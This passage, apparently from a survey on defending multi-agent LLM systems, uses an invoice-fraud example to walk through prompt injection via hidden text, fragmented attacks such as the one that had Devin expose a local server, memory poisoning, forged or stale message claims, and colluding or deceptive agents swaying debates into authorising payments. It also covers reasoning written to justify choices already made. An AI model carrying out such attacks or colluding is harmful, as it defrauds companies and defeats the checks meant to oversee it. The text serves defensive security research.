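Filters also struggle when a user lets the content determine what the agent does. Ma and colleagues compare "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street", which fully specifies the action, with a request to do all the tasks on a to-do list at some web address. On tasks of the second kind, the standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the two more specific kinds. An attacker who can write on the to-do list can add an ordinary-looking item, which gives a classifier trained to find suspicious commands little to detect.

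### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Filters try to recognise attacks, but a system can also be designed to depend less on recognising them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees of this kind, so their designs deliberately give up some of the agent's freedom.

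#### Fixing the plan first

In the plan-then-execute design, the agent decides on its actions before it reads anything untrusted. Applied to the invoice system, it would work like this:

1. The clerk asks the orchestrator to process an invoice.
2. Before any agent opens the email, the orchestrator writes a fixed list of steps: read the invoice, read the order, read the register entry, compare them, request payment.
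3. Software outside the model allows those tool calls, in that order, and no others.
4. The intake agent opens the email, and the hidden text asks for a change to the register. The list contains no such step, so the change can't happen.

The payment then goes to the account already in the register, which belongs to the real supplier.

The design protects the choice of actions but not their content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient or add a second email, but it can rewrite the message. If the invoice system's plan were to pay the account given on the invoice, the criminal would get the money even though the system followed its plan.

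The drawback of a fixed plan is that somebody has to foresee every step. Suppose the invoice covers only part of an order, and the checking agent needs a delivery record that isn't on the list. The system then has to stop or make a new plan that takes the untrusted invoice into account, which partly defeats the purpose. *Twin Agent* (2026) makes this objection about software engineering, where an agent must keep checking results and changing its approach. Paying invoices is much more regular, so a fixed plan suits it well.

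Even a crude version of the idea seems to work. The tool filter in the table only removes tools the task shouldn't need, without fixing the order of steps or looking at parameters. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates AgentDojo's published GPT-4o results for 76 tasks. Attack success was similar with the tool filter (6.5%) and a classifier (7.9%). But the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks with the tool filter and only 42.1% with the classifier, compared with 67.1% with no defence.

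#### Restricting what a reader can answer

Another design gives the untrusted text to an isolated model that has no tools and can answer only in a restricted form. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds this month's invoices among a company's files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only true or false to indicate whether it contains an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to wrongly mark it as an invoice, but it can't make the agent send other files to an attacker.

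*L3M* (2026) applies this to bug reports that anyone can write. An isolated model reads the report and answers one question with "yes", "no" or "unclear", and software treats any other reply, a failure or a timeout as "unclear". *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) allows more kinds of answers: true or false, a number, a date, or an item from a fixed list.

The invoice company already has part of this protection, because its intake agent can't edit the register or make payments, but it doesn't limit what that agent may pass to the others. Such a limit would lose some information. If a supplier writes that half the order is delayed and asks for half the payment now, the other agents would receive this only if someone had thought in advance to ask about partial deliveries.

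#### Passing values nobody reads

Sometimes an agent has to use untrusted text that can't be reduced to a simple answer, such as an email address. In the dual LLM design, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. When the quarantined model finds the address, software stores it under a label such as VAR1. The privileged model can then ask the software to send a message to VAR1 without seeing the address, which the software fills in when the tool runs. Instructions hidden in the text therefore never reach the model that makes the decisions.

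CaMeL develops this further by having its privileged model write the whole task as a short program. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a custom interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. A policy for the invoice system could forbid any payment to an account number that came from an email. CaMeL closes much of the gap that plan-then-execute leaves, provided that someone has written the right policy and the trust labels stay with the data.

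The privileged model has to write code for a tool's output before seeing it, so it needs a description of the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, reports that its agents needed full descriptions of these formats to complete a reasonable share of tasks. It treats writing them as a modest, one-off job for each set of tools. That is probably fair for five invoice agents with stable software, but less so for agents that constantly meet new tools. According to Bhagwatkar and colleagues, CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent.

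#### What the structural designs cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but later measurements by Ma and colleagues are less favourable. Of the ten defences they tested, CaMeL was the most effective overall but caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models. These results are better evidence than the CaMeL row in the table above because they come from running all ten defences on the same models and tasks.

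Other structural defences varied widely in how much they reduced task completion. DRIFT, which ties the agent to a plan and also uses an LLM to look for conflicting instructions, reduced the share of tasks Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent, which limits tool calls to a policy derived from the user's request, reduced it by at most 7 percentage points, as did ROPE. With any of these three in place, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time, even on tasks where the content determined what the agent should do. For many of those tasks, Progent and DRIFT allow only tools that read data, so an injected request to change something fails however the attacker words it. The agent also can't carry out a genuine to-do list that asks for changes.

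For the invoice company, this evidence favours a fixed plan, narrow output from the intake agent and strict rules on the payment tool. A filter such as the Sanitizer is a reasonable addition, but the company shouldn't rely on it to stop a payment.

### Harmless fragments that combine

All these checks are weaker when applied to one piece of content at a time. They would pass both emails mentioned earlier, one with a bare account number and one asking for payment to "the number already supplied". The account number is well formed, the payment request contains no account number to verify, and both emails are short and don't look like injections.

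Chang and colleagues report a case of this kind with Devin, a commercial coding agent. One web page led Devin to start a local server that displayed its files, then sent Devin to a second page, which had it open the server to the public internet. A developer may well have good reasons to start a local server, so a filter that judged each page separately could easily pass the first.

The pieces can also come from different parts of a multi-agent system. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) puts one piece in a user's request and the other in the hidden instructions of a compromised agent. It tests each piece alone and then both together, which isolates the effect of combining them. The attack rarely worked with one piece, but worked much more often when the request reached the compromised agent. Guard models that inspect single messages did not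 reliably detect it.

An orchestrator can produce the fragments itself. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks for a live feed of customer account data so that board members can see it on their own devices. The orchestrator divides the request into three subtasks, which extract the records, reformat them, and publish them with automatic updates. Each subtask is routine, but together they put personal data on an outside service without the approval that company policy requires.

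The reason that single checks fail here is easy to write down. Let *f(Tᵢ)* be the highest score that any classifier gives to subtask *Tᵢ*, and let *τ* be the score at which the software blocks it. The whole plan passes if

max *f(Tᵢ)* < *τ*

where the maximum runs over all the subtasks. Nothing in this condition depends on how the subtasks fit together. If each one really is harmless by itself, even a perfect classifier of single subtasks will pass them all.

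Ahad and colleagues tried 14 such requests and counted 10 of the resulting plans as successful attacks. They propose checking the whole plan before any agent starts, using an LLM judge and software that tracks where data flows. They report that this caught all 10 attacks with no false positives. But the judge could not have missed any of the 10, because a plan counted as an attack only if the same judge had already called it unsafe. A separate model had rated all 14 plans as clear policy violations, which suggests that the judge may have missed four. The data-flow rules, which flagged nine of the 10, are better evidence because they were not part of the definition of an attack.

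Parameter rules on the final tool call also help, because the harmful values must appear together there. The request to edit the register must contain the complete account number, however many emails the criminal uses, and software can compare that number with one the company obtained independently. This works well for a single decisive action like a payment, but less well for the customer data, where no single step is obviously wrong.

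How finely an orchestrator divides a task also affects whether the orchestrator itself detects the danger. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested this on 80 risky tasks, using a system in which an orchestrator directs an agent that operates a computer's screen. The orchestrator refused five of the tasks when it had to split them into steps as small as typing a username. It refused more, but still only 15 of the 80, when it had to describe each task as a whole, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money.

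## Verifying messages and shared memory

Filters and format rules check a message's content. The receiving agent also needs to verify who wrote the message, whether it is new, and where its content came from. Mutual TLS can't show who wrote a message that has passed through an orchestrator or waited in a queue, so the message must carry proof of its origin.

### Checking a signed message

Suppose the checking agent asks the records agent for supplier 118's bank account. The records agent signs its reply, and software inspects the reply before the checking agent's model reads it.

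| Field | Example | What the receiving software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Records agent | The signature matches the public key registered for this agent. |
| Recipient | Checking agent | The name is the receiving agent's own. |
| Task | Invoice 2207 | The task is open, and both agents are working on it. |
| Sequence number | 3 | The last message accepted from this sender on this task was number 2. |
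| Time | 10:04:12, 1 December 2026 | The time falls within the last five minutes. |
| Nonce | 7f3a91c2 | This random number has not appeared before. |
| Content | Supplier 118, account ending 2093 | The content has the expected format. |
| Earlier messages | Hashes of the signed messages this reply builds on | Each earlier message has a valid signature and matches its hash. |
| Signature | A long number computed from every field above | No field has changed since the sender signed. |

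*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) includes most of these fields in its sample message, in which an employee assigns a customer's complaint to an agent. The signature has to cover every field, because if it covered only the content, an attacker could take a reply of "approved" from one invoice and attach it to another.

The sequence number, time and nonce protect against replay, in which an attacker resends a genuine message, perhaps to get an invoice paid twice. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for signing users' messages to agents, rejects a message unless its time is within 300 seconds, its signature is valid and its nonce is new. The time limit also lets the software delete old nonces, because it would reject those messages as too old anyway. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) requires all running copies of a receiving agent to share one record of accepted messages. Otherwise an attacker could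 resend an accepted payment request to a second copy.

Harmless changes can break a signature too. Budzyn and colleagues point out that an agent may slightly alter a message in JSON, a common text format, when it reads the message and writes it out again to forward it. The hash then no longer matches, and the chain of earlier messages fails the check. Both sides can avoid this by converting the message to a standard form before they sign or check it, as *AEX* (2026) does. Budzyn and colleagues prefer a binary format that always encodes the same data in the same way. They also warn that messages grow as each agent adds its own proof.

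*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) instead proposes signing only the parts of a model's response that determine what the agent executes, such as tool calls and their arguments. Changes to the surrounding prose then do not invalidate the signature. This would be unsafe in the invoice system, where agents act on one another's prose.

Agents at different companies may not be online at the same time. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works much like email. The sending company's server signs each message, and the receiving company's server checks and stores it. The signature stays with the message, so an agent that comes online later can check it again. The receiving side also requires the signing key to belong to the domain in the sender's address, so an attacker with a valid key for one domain can't sign as another. In a test on a single machine,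 the two servers added about 2.7 milliseconds to a typical message.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the records agent's private key signed these fields and that nobody has altered them since. It does not prove that the content is true or that nobody manipulated the agent before it signed.

Suppose the hidden text in the fraudulent invoice reaches the records agent and causes it to reply that supplier 118's account now ends in 4471, which is the criminal's. The records agent signs this reply and so, in Ghosh's words, "signs its own lie". The reply passes every check in the table because it does come from the records agent, is new, and concerns the right task.

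When a company's server signs messages on behalf of its agents, the signature does not show which agent wrote a message. Qiu and colleagues note that their server's signature confirms only which company the message came from, so other checks are needed to establish the author's identity and permissions.

Signatures help when a message contains a false claim of authority. If the records agent writes that the finance officer has approved the new account, software built like *aiAuthZ* ignores the claim, because it grants permissions based only on the sender's verified identity.

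### Checking the claim itself

Receiving software can also require evidence that the sender could not have made up. In Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a separate service records agents' tool calls and people's approvals in a log that the agents cannot write to. Suppose one agent asks another to refund $120 and adds that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for the order. The message must include the log's record of Alice's approval, which the receiving software checks against the log. It marks the claim as proven if the record is in the log and covers this refund, unproven if the evidence is missing or is only the sender's own word, and failed if the records contradict the claim.

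Ghosh tested PCM and other protocols on 926 messages, 712 of which contained a false claim or some other deception, such as a replay. Plain A2A, the agent communication standard, accepted all 712 because it cannot check them. Models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712, and a combination of three of them accepted about half. PCM accepted 10 and let through another 76 marked as unproven, so the protection depends on the receiving agent acting only on proven claims. Ghosh designed both PCM and the test, and an attacker might use deceptions that the test does not include.

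All 10 errors involved stale evidence. A log can prove that something happened, but not that it still holds. For example, a sender cited tests that some software had passed, but someone had since changed the code and it now failed them.

For a fact that can change, the receiving software should therefore look up the current value in an authoritative record, the one the company has agreed to rely on. In the invoice system, this is the supplier register. When the payment agent requests a transfer to supplier 118, the payment software uses the account number in the register, not the one in the agents' messages, and blocks the payment if the two differ. It also blocks the payment if the register is unavailable.

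This stops a manipulated agent that only reports a false account number, but it doesn't help if the agent has already changed the register. The parameter rules on tool calls have the same limit. PCM wouldn't stop a payment to the changed account either, since the log would correctly prove that the account came from the register. The company can treat the register as authoritative for payments only if it verifies changes independently, for example by calling the phone number in the supplier's original contract.

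### Trust labels

The register's software can apply that stricter check only if it has a record that the new number came from an email. For messages between agents, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the sender, receiver and role, the content, the evidence cited, the task delegated, and whether anyone has verified the claim.

A trust label reduces this history to a tag that software can check quickly. The simplest scheme has two levels, trusted and untrusted. If *L(x)* is the label of item *x*, and untrusted ranks below trusted, then anything an agent produces from *x* and *y* gets the label

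*L(z)* = min(*L(x)*, *L(y)*)

If any of a model's inputs is untrusted, its output is untrusted too. Suppose the orchestrator summarizes the trusted purchase order and the untrusted invoice email together. The whole summary is untrusted, even a sentence that only repeats the purchase order. The rule applies to the whole output because software can't reliably tell which inputs influenced it.

In the invoice fraud, the criminal's account number would start as untrusted in the email and stay untrusted in the intake agent's message and the orchestrator's request to the records agent. The register's software accepts changes only from trusted data, so it would block the edit. A polite or plausible email would not change this, because the software does not evaluate the wording.

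The same method can protect secrets if each item's label lists who may read it. Anything derived from two items is then open only to people who may read both.

### How FIDES enforces labels

Microsoft researchers built FIDES, an agent that works this way, for *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). Information-flow control means using labels to restrict where data can go and what it can influence. Like CaMeL, FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. Suppose a user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to the calendar:

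1. The planning model calls the email tool. Software labels the emails untrusted, stores them, and shows the model only their variable names. The model has read nothing untrusted, so its own label is still trusted.
2. The planning model has an isolated model read the emails and answer whether they contain a meeting request. The isolated model can reply only "true" or "false".
3. The answer comes from untrusted text, but its label also records that it can only be true or false. The company's policy can allow the planning model to use an answer this limited.
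4. If the answer is "true", the isolated model extracts the date and participants. The planning model passes these to the calendar tool by variable name, without reading them.
5. Before the calendar tool runs, software checks the labels on the request and its details against the policy.

A malicious email could still put a false meeting in the calendar. It couldn't make the agent send the user's mailbox to a stranger.

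Unlike CaMeL's planning model, FIDES can also open a variable and read the untrusted text in full. FIDES then becomes untrusted itself, so the policy blocks it from taking consequential actions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, though without the restricted answers in step 2. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text reduced this to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to zero. An ordinary agent with labels and policy checks also had zero, even without hiding text. The policy checks therefore provide the guarantee, and hiding text mainly helps the agent complete more tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

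| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Better models use the variables more effectively. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file.

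The finding of zero successful attacks depends on several assumptions. Costa and colleagues treat the user, the model and the tool descriptions as trusted, so the guarantee doesn't cover a dishonest employee. They also don't count an attack as successful if it only changes the wording of a text, such as a summary, without changing the agent's actions or leaking secrets. FIDES tracks only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer a little about the secrets it has read.

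The labels must also be correct. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the test set used it, so they missed none of the fields those attacks used. A company doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face. If it labelled emails from known suppliers as trusted, the invoice fraud would succeed, because the criminal writes from a real supplier's mailbox.

### Keeping the label when a model rewrites the text

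FIDES is a single agent, and its software handles every piece of data. In a multi-agent system, labels also have to stay attached to data when agents send it to each other. Suppose the intake agent receives the account number with a note that it comes from an unconfirmed email, then writes to the orchestrator, "Supplier 118's account now ends in 4471." The message repeats the number correctly but omits the note, so it presents an unconfirmed request as a fact.

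Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how claims change along a chain of five agents, each of which wrote a summary for the next. They used claims that the available evidence from Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted. When the agents passed on plain text, 63% of claims kept their original meaning to the end of a chain in which all agents ran on the same model, and 31% did in a chain of five different models. When each claim came with a record of its source, evidence and unsupported status, the figures rose to 97% and 96%.

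The models did not copy these records reliably. In chains that used one model, each stage kept 84% to 94% of the records complete. In the mixed chain, the fourth model, Mistral 7B, preserved only 65%. Cao and Dou compared each agent's records with what that agent had received, but did not measure how many survived the whole chain. If losses at each stage were independent and no later stage restored lost records, about 60% would survive all five stages of a one-model chain. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably do better. But ordinary software can copy a label without error, so there is little reason to use a model for this.

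Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, put the labels in a software layer that carries all tool calls and all messages between agents:

1. When a tool returns text from an untrusted source, the layer creates a record of it, labels the record untrusted, and signs it with a key that no agent holds.
2. The layer notes in a ledger that this agent has now been exposed to untrusted text.
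3. If the agent sends a message to another agent, the layer marks the recipient as exposed too.
4. When an agent requests a critical action, the layer traces the request's inputs through the ledger. It blocks the action if any input is untrusted or if the agent has been exposed.

The intake agent could paraphrase the email in any way, and the orchestrator would still be marked as exposed.

The layer needs both the ledger and the signatures. Without the ledger, a compromised agent could take the genuine "trusted" label of a harmless file and attach it to a request that the attacker's text prompted, and the agent could forge a label on data going to another organisation, which can't see the ledger, if there were no signatures. Yocam and colleagues confirmed this by removing each part in turn. With both in place, the layer blocked all 24 test attacks, which hid instructions in images, while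 a keyword scanner missed 15. The layer can't track text that reaches an agent by another route, such as a shared chat channel outside its control.

Software can also apply rules to particular fields in messages between agents. *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires agents to send structured messages, and a monitor checks the sender, recipient and content before delivery. In a hospital system, one rule removes patients' phone numbers from messages to a supervisor. In tests on three multi-agent systems, Maris reduced the success rate of attacks seeking private data to 0% and added about 5% to the running time. Maris does not check whether a message is true, so it would deliver the criminal's account number to any agent allowed to receive account numbers.

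Maris can also require one event to precede another, such as a patient search within the hour before any message to patients. The invoice company could use such a rule to block a change of account unless the log shows a recent phone call confirming it.

### Shared memory

A false message affects the agents that read it at the time, but a false entry in shared memory can also affect later tasks, when nobody has reason to think of its source. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document an agent finds in a routine web search can corrupt the agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an attack on Google Gemini's memory as a real example.

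An attacker may be able to plant false entries in the memory without permission to write to it. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that did this by sending the agent ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey of 116 papers tests attacks that develop across sessions, so there is little evidence on how well defences work against them.

The first protection is to limit who can write. In the invoice system only the records agent should be able to edit the register, and the other agents should have to submit proposals. That alone is not enough, because the records agent is the one the criminal manipulates. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes attaching the verified source of each message to its content as a label, and keeping the label when the content enters memory. The register could then hold an untrusted entry in quarantine,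 where staff can see it but the payment software can't use it:

| Version | Account ending | Source | Label | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2093 | Signed supplier contract | Trusted | In use |
| 2 | 4471 | Email received on 1 December, passed on by the intake agent | Untrusted | In quarantine; expires on 15 December |

The old version stays in place, so payments continue to the real supplier while someone checks the new number. If nobody confirms the new number within two weeks, it expires. Expiry is also useful for confirmed entries because it limits how long an undetected false one can do damage. But a company that let its suppliers' bank details expire every month would spend a lot of time reconfirming them.

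*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends version history, expiry, integrity checks, and rollback to earlier versions for agents' memory. An integrity check can work by storing a hash of the previous version in each new one. If an attacker with direct access to the database edits version 1, its hash no longer matches the one stored in version 2. The mismatch shows that someone changed an old entry, but like a signature, the check can't detect an entry that was false from the start.

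Agents also copy what they read into plans, summaries and other entries. Yang and colleagues observe that the way a system stores its memory determines whether anyone can later trace and repair what agents derived from a bad entry. Each entry should therefore list the entries it came from. If those links are missing, an auditing tool may be able to reconstruct them from records of what the agents did. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes one such tool, NeuroTaint, which looks for untrusted text that agents have paraphrased, let influence a decision, or reused in a later session. NeuroTaint runs after the agents have acted, so it can't block a payment.

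### Restoring trust

Labels can only move down under the propagation rule, so untrusted status spreads. Once the orchestrator has read one supplier's email, everything it writes is untrusted, and so is everything the other agents write after reading its messages. Soon the payment agent can't pay any invoice. This spread can severely limit what agents complete. In the FIDES test, the ordinary agent completed 20% of the Slack tasks with policy checks on, down from 93%.

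A company can slow the spread by starting each invoice with agents that have read nothing else, and by hiding untrusted text or reducing it to a restricted answer, as FIDES does. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that identifies which inputs influenced a model's response, then regenerates the response from those inputs alone, so that it takes its label from fewer sources.

Some tasks will still require raising a label from untrusted to trusted. Software can do this automatically for a single value by checking it against an authoritative record. If the account number on an emailed invoice matches a trusted entry in the register, the software can treat that number as trusted, while the rest of the email stays untrusted. Yocam and colleagues' system lets an authorised party clear a specific source and logs each decision for audit. In their test, the system completed all the legitimate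 tasks with this option and 67% without it.

A person can also endorse data as trusted instead of approving actions one at a time. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email as untrusted, a person has to approve all ten actions, but if the person endorses the email first, the agent can carry them out without asking.

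Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES and chooses between the two. It also knows the policies in advance, so it can plan around them. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 human interventions across the tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES. Prudentia completed 73% of the tasks and FIDES completed 76%. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of tasks with no human help, compared with 24% for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action.

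These figures come from runs without attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assume that people make the right decision each time. If that assumption is wrong, endorsement is riskier than approval, because one mistake can authorise many actions. A clerk who endorsed the fraudulent invoice after viewing it on screen would also endorse its white text, and the agents would then treat that text as trusted instructions. The company should therefore ask people to endorse individual values, such as "account ending 4471, received by email", and only after confirming them with the supplier by phone.

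## When agreement between agents counts as evidence

To save time, a company may have a second agent confirm a supplier's account number instead of phoning the supplier. The agent's confirmation is evidence that the number is correct only if the agent would probably have objected to a false one. Agents that share a model, a source or a conversation may approve a false number as readily as a true one.

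### Reviewers, votes and debates

A reviewer is an agent that accepts or rejects another agent's work. In a vote, several agents judge the same thing and software counts the answers. In a debate, agents either read one another's arguments and revise their answers or argue before a judge, which may be a person or another model.

Current models are often poor reviewers. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of which were wrong. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and three strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The reviewers might have done better with more information about each request.

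A critic can help a weak judge assess a stronger model's work. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved coding and logic problems, a critic argued for or against each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings, the judge did better with the critic than with only the solver's defence. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique is probably enough.

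People seem to benefit from debate more reliably than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar science and technology. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two AI models, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy.

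### The arithmetic of three votes

Suppose three agents check an invoice and the majority decides. The numbers here are illustrative. If each agent errs 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a wrong majority is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The first term covers the cases where exactly two agents err, and the second covers the case where all three do. Voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

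Now suppose a shared cause, such as a misleading document, makes all three err together 5% of the time, and each agent still errs 10% of the time overall. Let *q* be an agent's chance of erring when the shared cause is absent. Then

0.05 + 0.95 × *q* = 0.10, so *q* ≈ 0.053

The majority is wrong whenever the shared cause is present, and also when at least two agents err separately:

0.05 + 0.95 × (3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³) ≈ 0.058

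The error rate is now about 5.8%, twice as high as with independent errors, and adding more voters cannot bring it below 5%.

Requiring all three to approve doesn't solve the problem, because with the shared cause they all approve a false invoice 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent.

Agents' agreement to approve an invoice is evidence that it is genuine to the extent that they are more likely to agree on a genuine invoice than on a false one. If an agent errs on 10% of invoices of each kind, its approval is nine times as likely for a genuine invoice (90% against 10%). Approval by three independent agents is 729 times as likely. With the shared cause, the ratio is only about 16 (81% against 5%), lower than the ratio of 81 for two independent agents. In the invoice fraud, the altered register is such a shared cause, so agreement among agents that consult it is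 no evidence about who owns the account.

### How often models make the same mistake

Models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. An AI judge tends to overrate models weaker than itself because it marks a mistake as correct when it would have made the same one.

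Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *φ*, their votes are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

independent ones. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, so their nine votes were worth 2.18. Their majority was right 72% of the time, against about 94% if they had erred independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Many of the questions were ones on which people disagree, so models may do better on a plain fact such as an account number.

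*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, although at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions.

| Panel and task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models, sentence inference (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli: nine models, sentence inference (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
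| Kohli: nine models, choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*: 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |

A company may not know in advance which model is best, and a vote can still beat the average model in the group. Kohli's nine models averaged about 68% on the first task.

Approving or rejecting work is closer to what a checking agent does. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 such votes from 28 models on facts, mathematics, code and common misconceptions. They estimated the correlation between the hidden scores behind each pair of votes, where 0 means independence and 1 means the models err on the same cases. Repeated votes from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, so the extra votes added almost nothing. The correlation between open-weight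 models from different families still averaged about 0.6.

In a simplified version of their model, where every agent is right with probability *p* and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents that are right 90% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, this comes to about 5%.

Li and Hai also varied the number of approvals required. When they chose it according to the costs of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting, and allowed for correlated errors, the expected cost was 15.7% lower than with a simple majority. Most of the reduction came from considering the costs of the two errors. A company that loses far more from a false payment than from a delayed one should therefore require more than a simple majority.

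### How agents sway one another

Debate can remove almost all the independence between agents' answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model answer questions, read each other's responses and answer again. Copies in a comparison group reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's responses. For two of the three models tested, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the copies' first answers, and the third model showed no clear gain. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than in the comparison group. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, their three votes were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without debate.

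The explanations agents give for changing their minds may be misleading. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had read the others' messages but had not yet written any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer when interrupted. Much of the reasoning they wrote afterwards probably justified a choice they had already made.

One dishonest member can make a group of agents much less likely to reach the truth. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of agents tried to establish the facts of a story. A majority reached the truth in 72.5% of 360 runs when everyone was honest, but in only 14.2% when one member was deceptive.

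*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects with newer models. Five agents debated a question for one round, and an orchestrator then chose the final answer. When three of the five colluded on a wrong answer, they overturned 28.3% of the answers that GPT-4o had got right without an attack, 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. A strict vote would have failed every time, because the colluders had a majority. The orchestrator probably did better because it compared the agents' evidence. But relying on the orchestrator makes it a single point of failure, and every attack succeeded when Liu and colleagues compromised it.

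Debate was less safe when the agents could act. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the user asked only for a change of address, but an injection sent the agents to a file containing a payment request. Two of the five agents at first recommended paying. After the debate, all five recommended it, and the orchestrator sent the money. A single agent given the same task read the file but changed only the address.

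An attacker may need only a few agents and a small lie to mislead a model. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested conformed to its peers, mainly when their answer was close to its own. Ten peers often had no more influence than five. Moving a model's answer in several small, plausible steps might therefore work better than trying to move it in one large step. Colluding agents can also coordinate through messages that look ordinary, and Yang and colleagues point out that checking message content can't establish that the senders are independent.

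### True statements that lead to a false conclusion

An attacker can mislead a group without controlling any of its members or telling it anything false. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, built a team of three agents to do this with social media posts about six real news events:

1. A writer drafts a story that uses only true posts but favours a false claim.
2. An editor splits the story into fragments and orders them so that readers infer a connection that doesn't exist.
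3. A director estimates whether a reader would believe the claim, rejects anything untrue and sends weak drafts back.
4. Fake accounts publish the fragments, so they look like independent reports.

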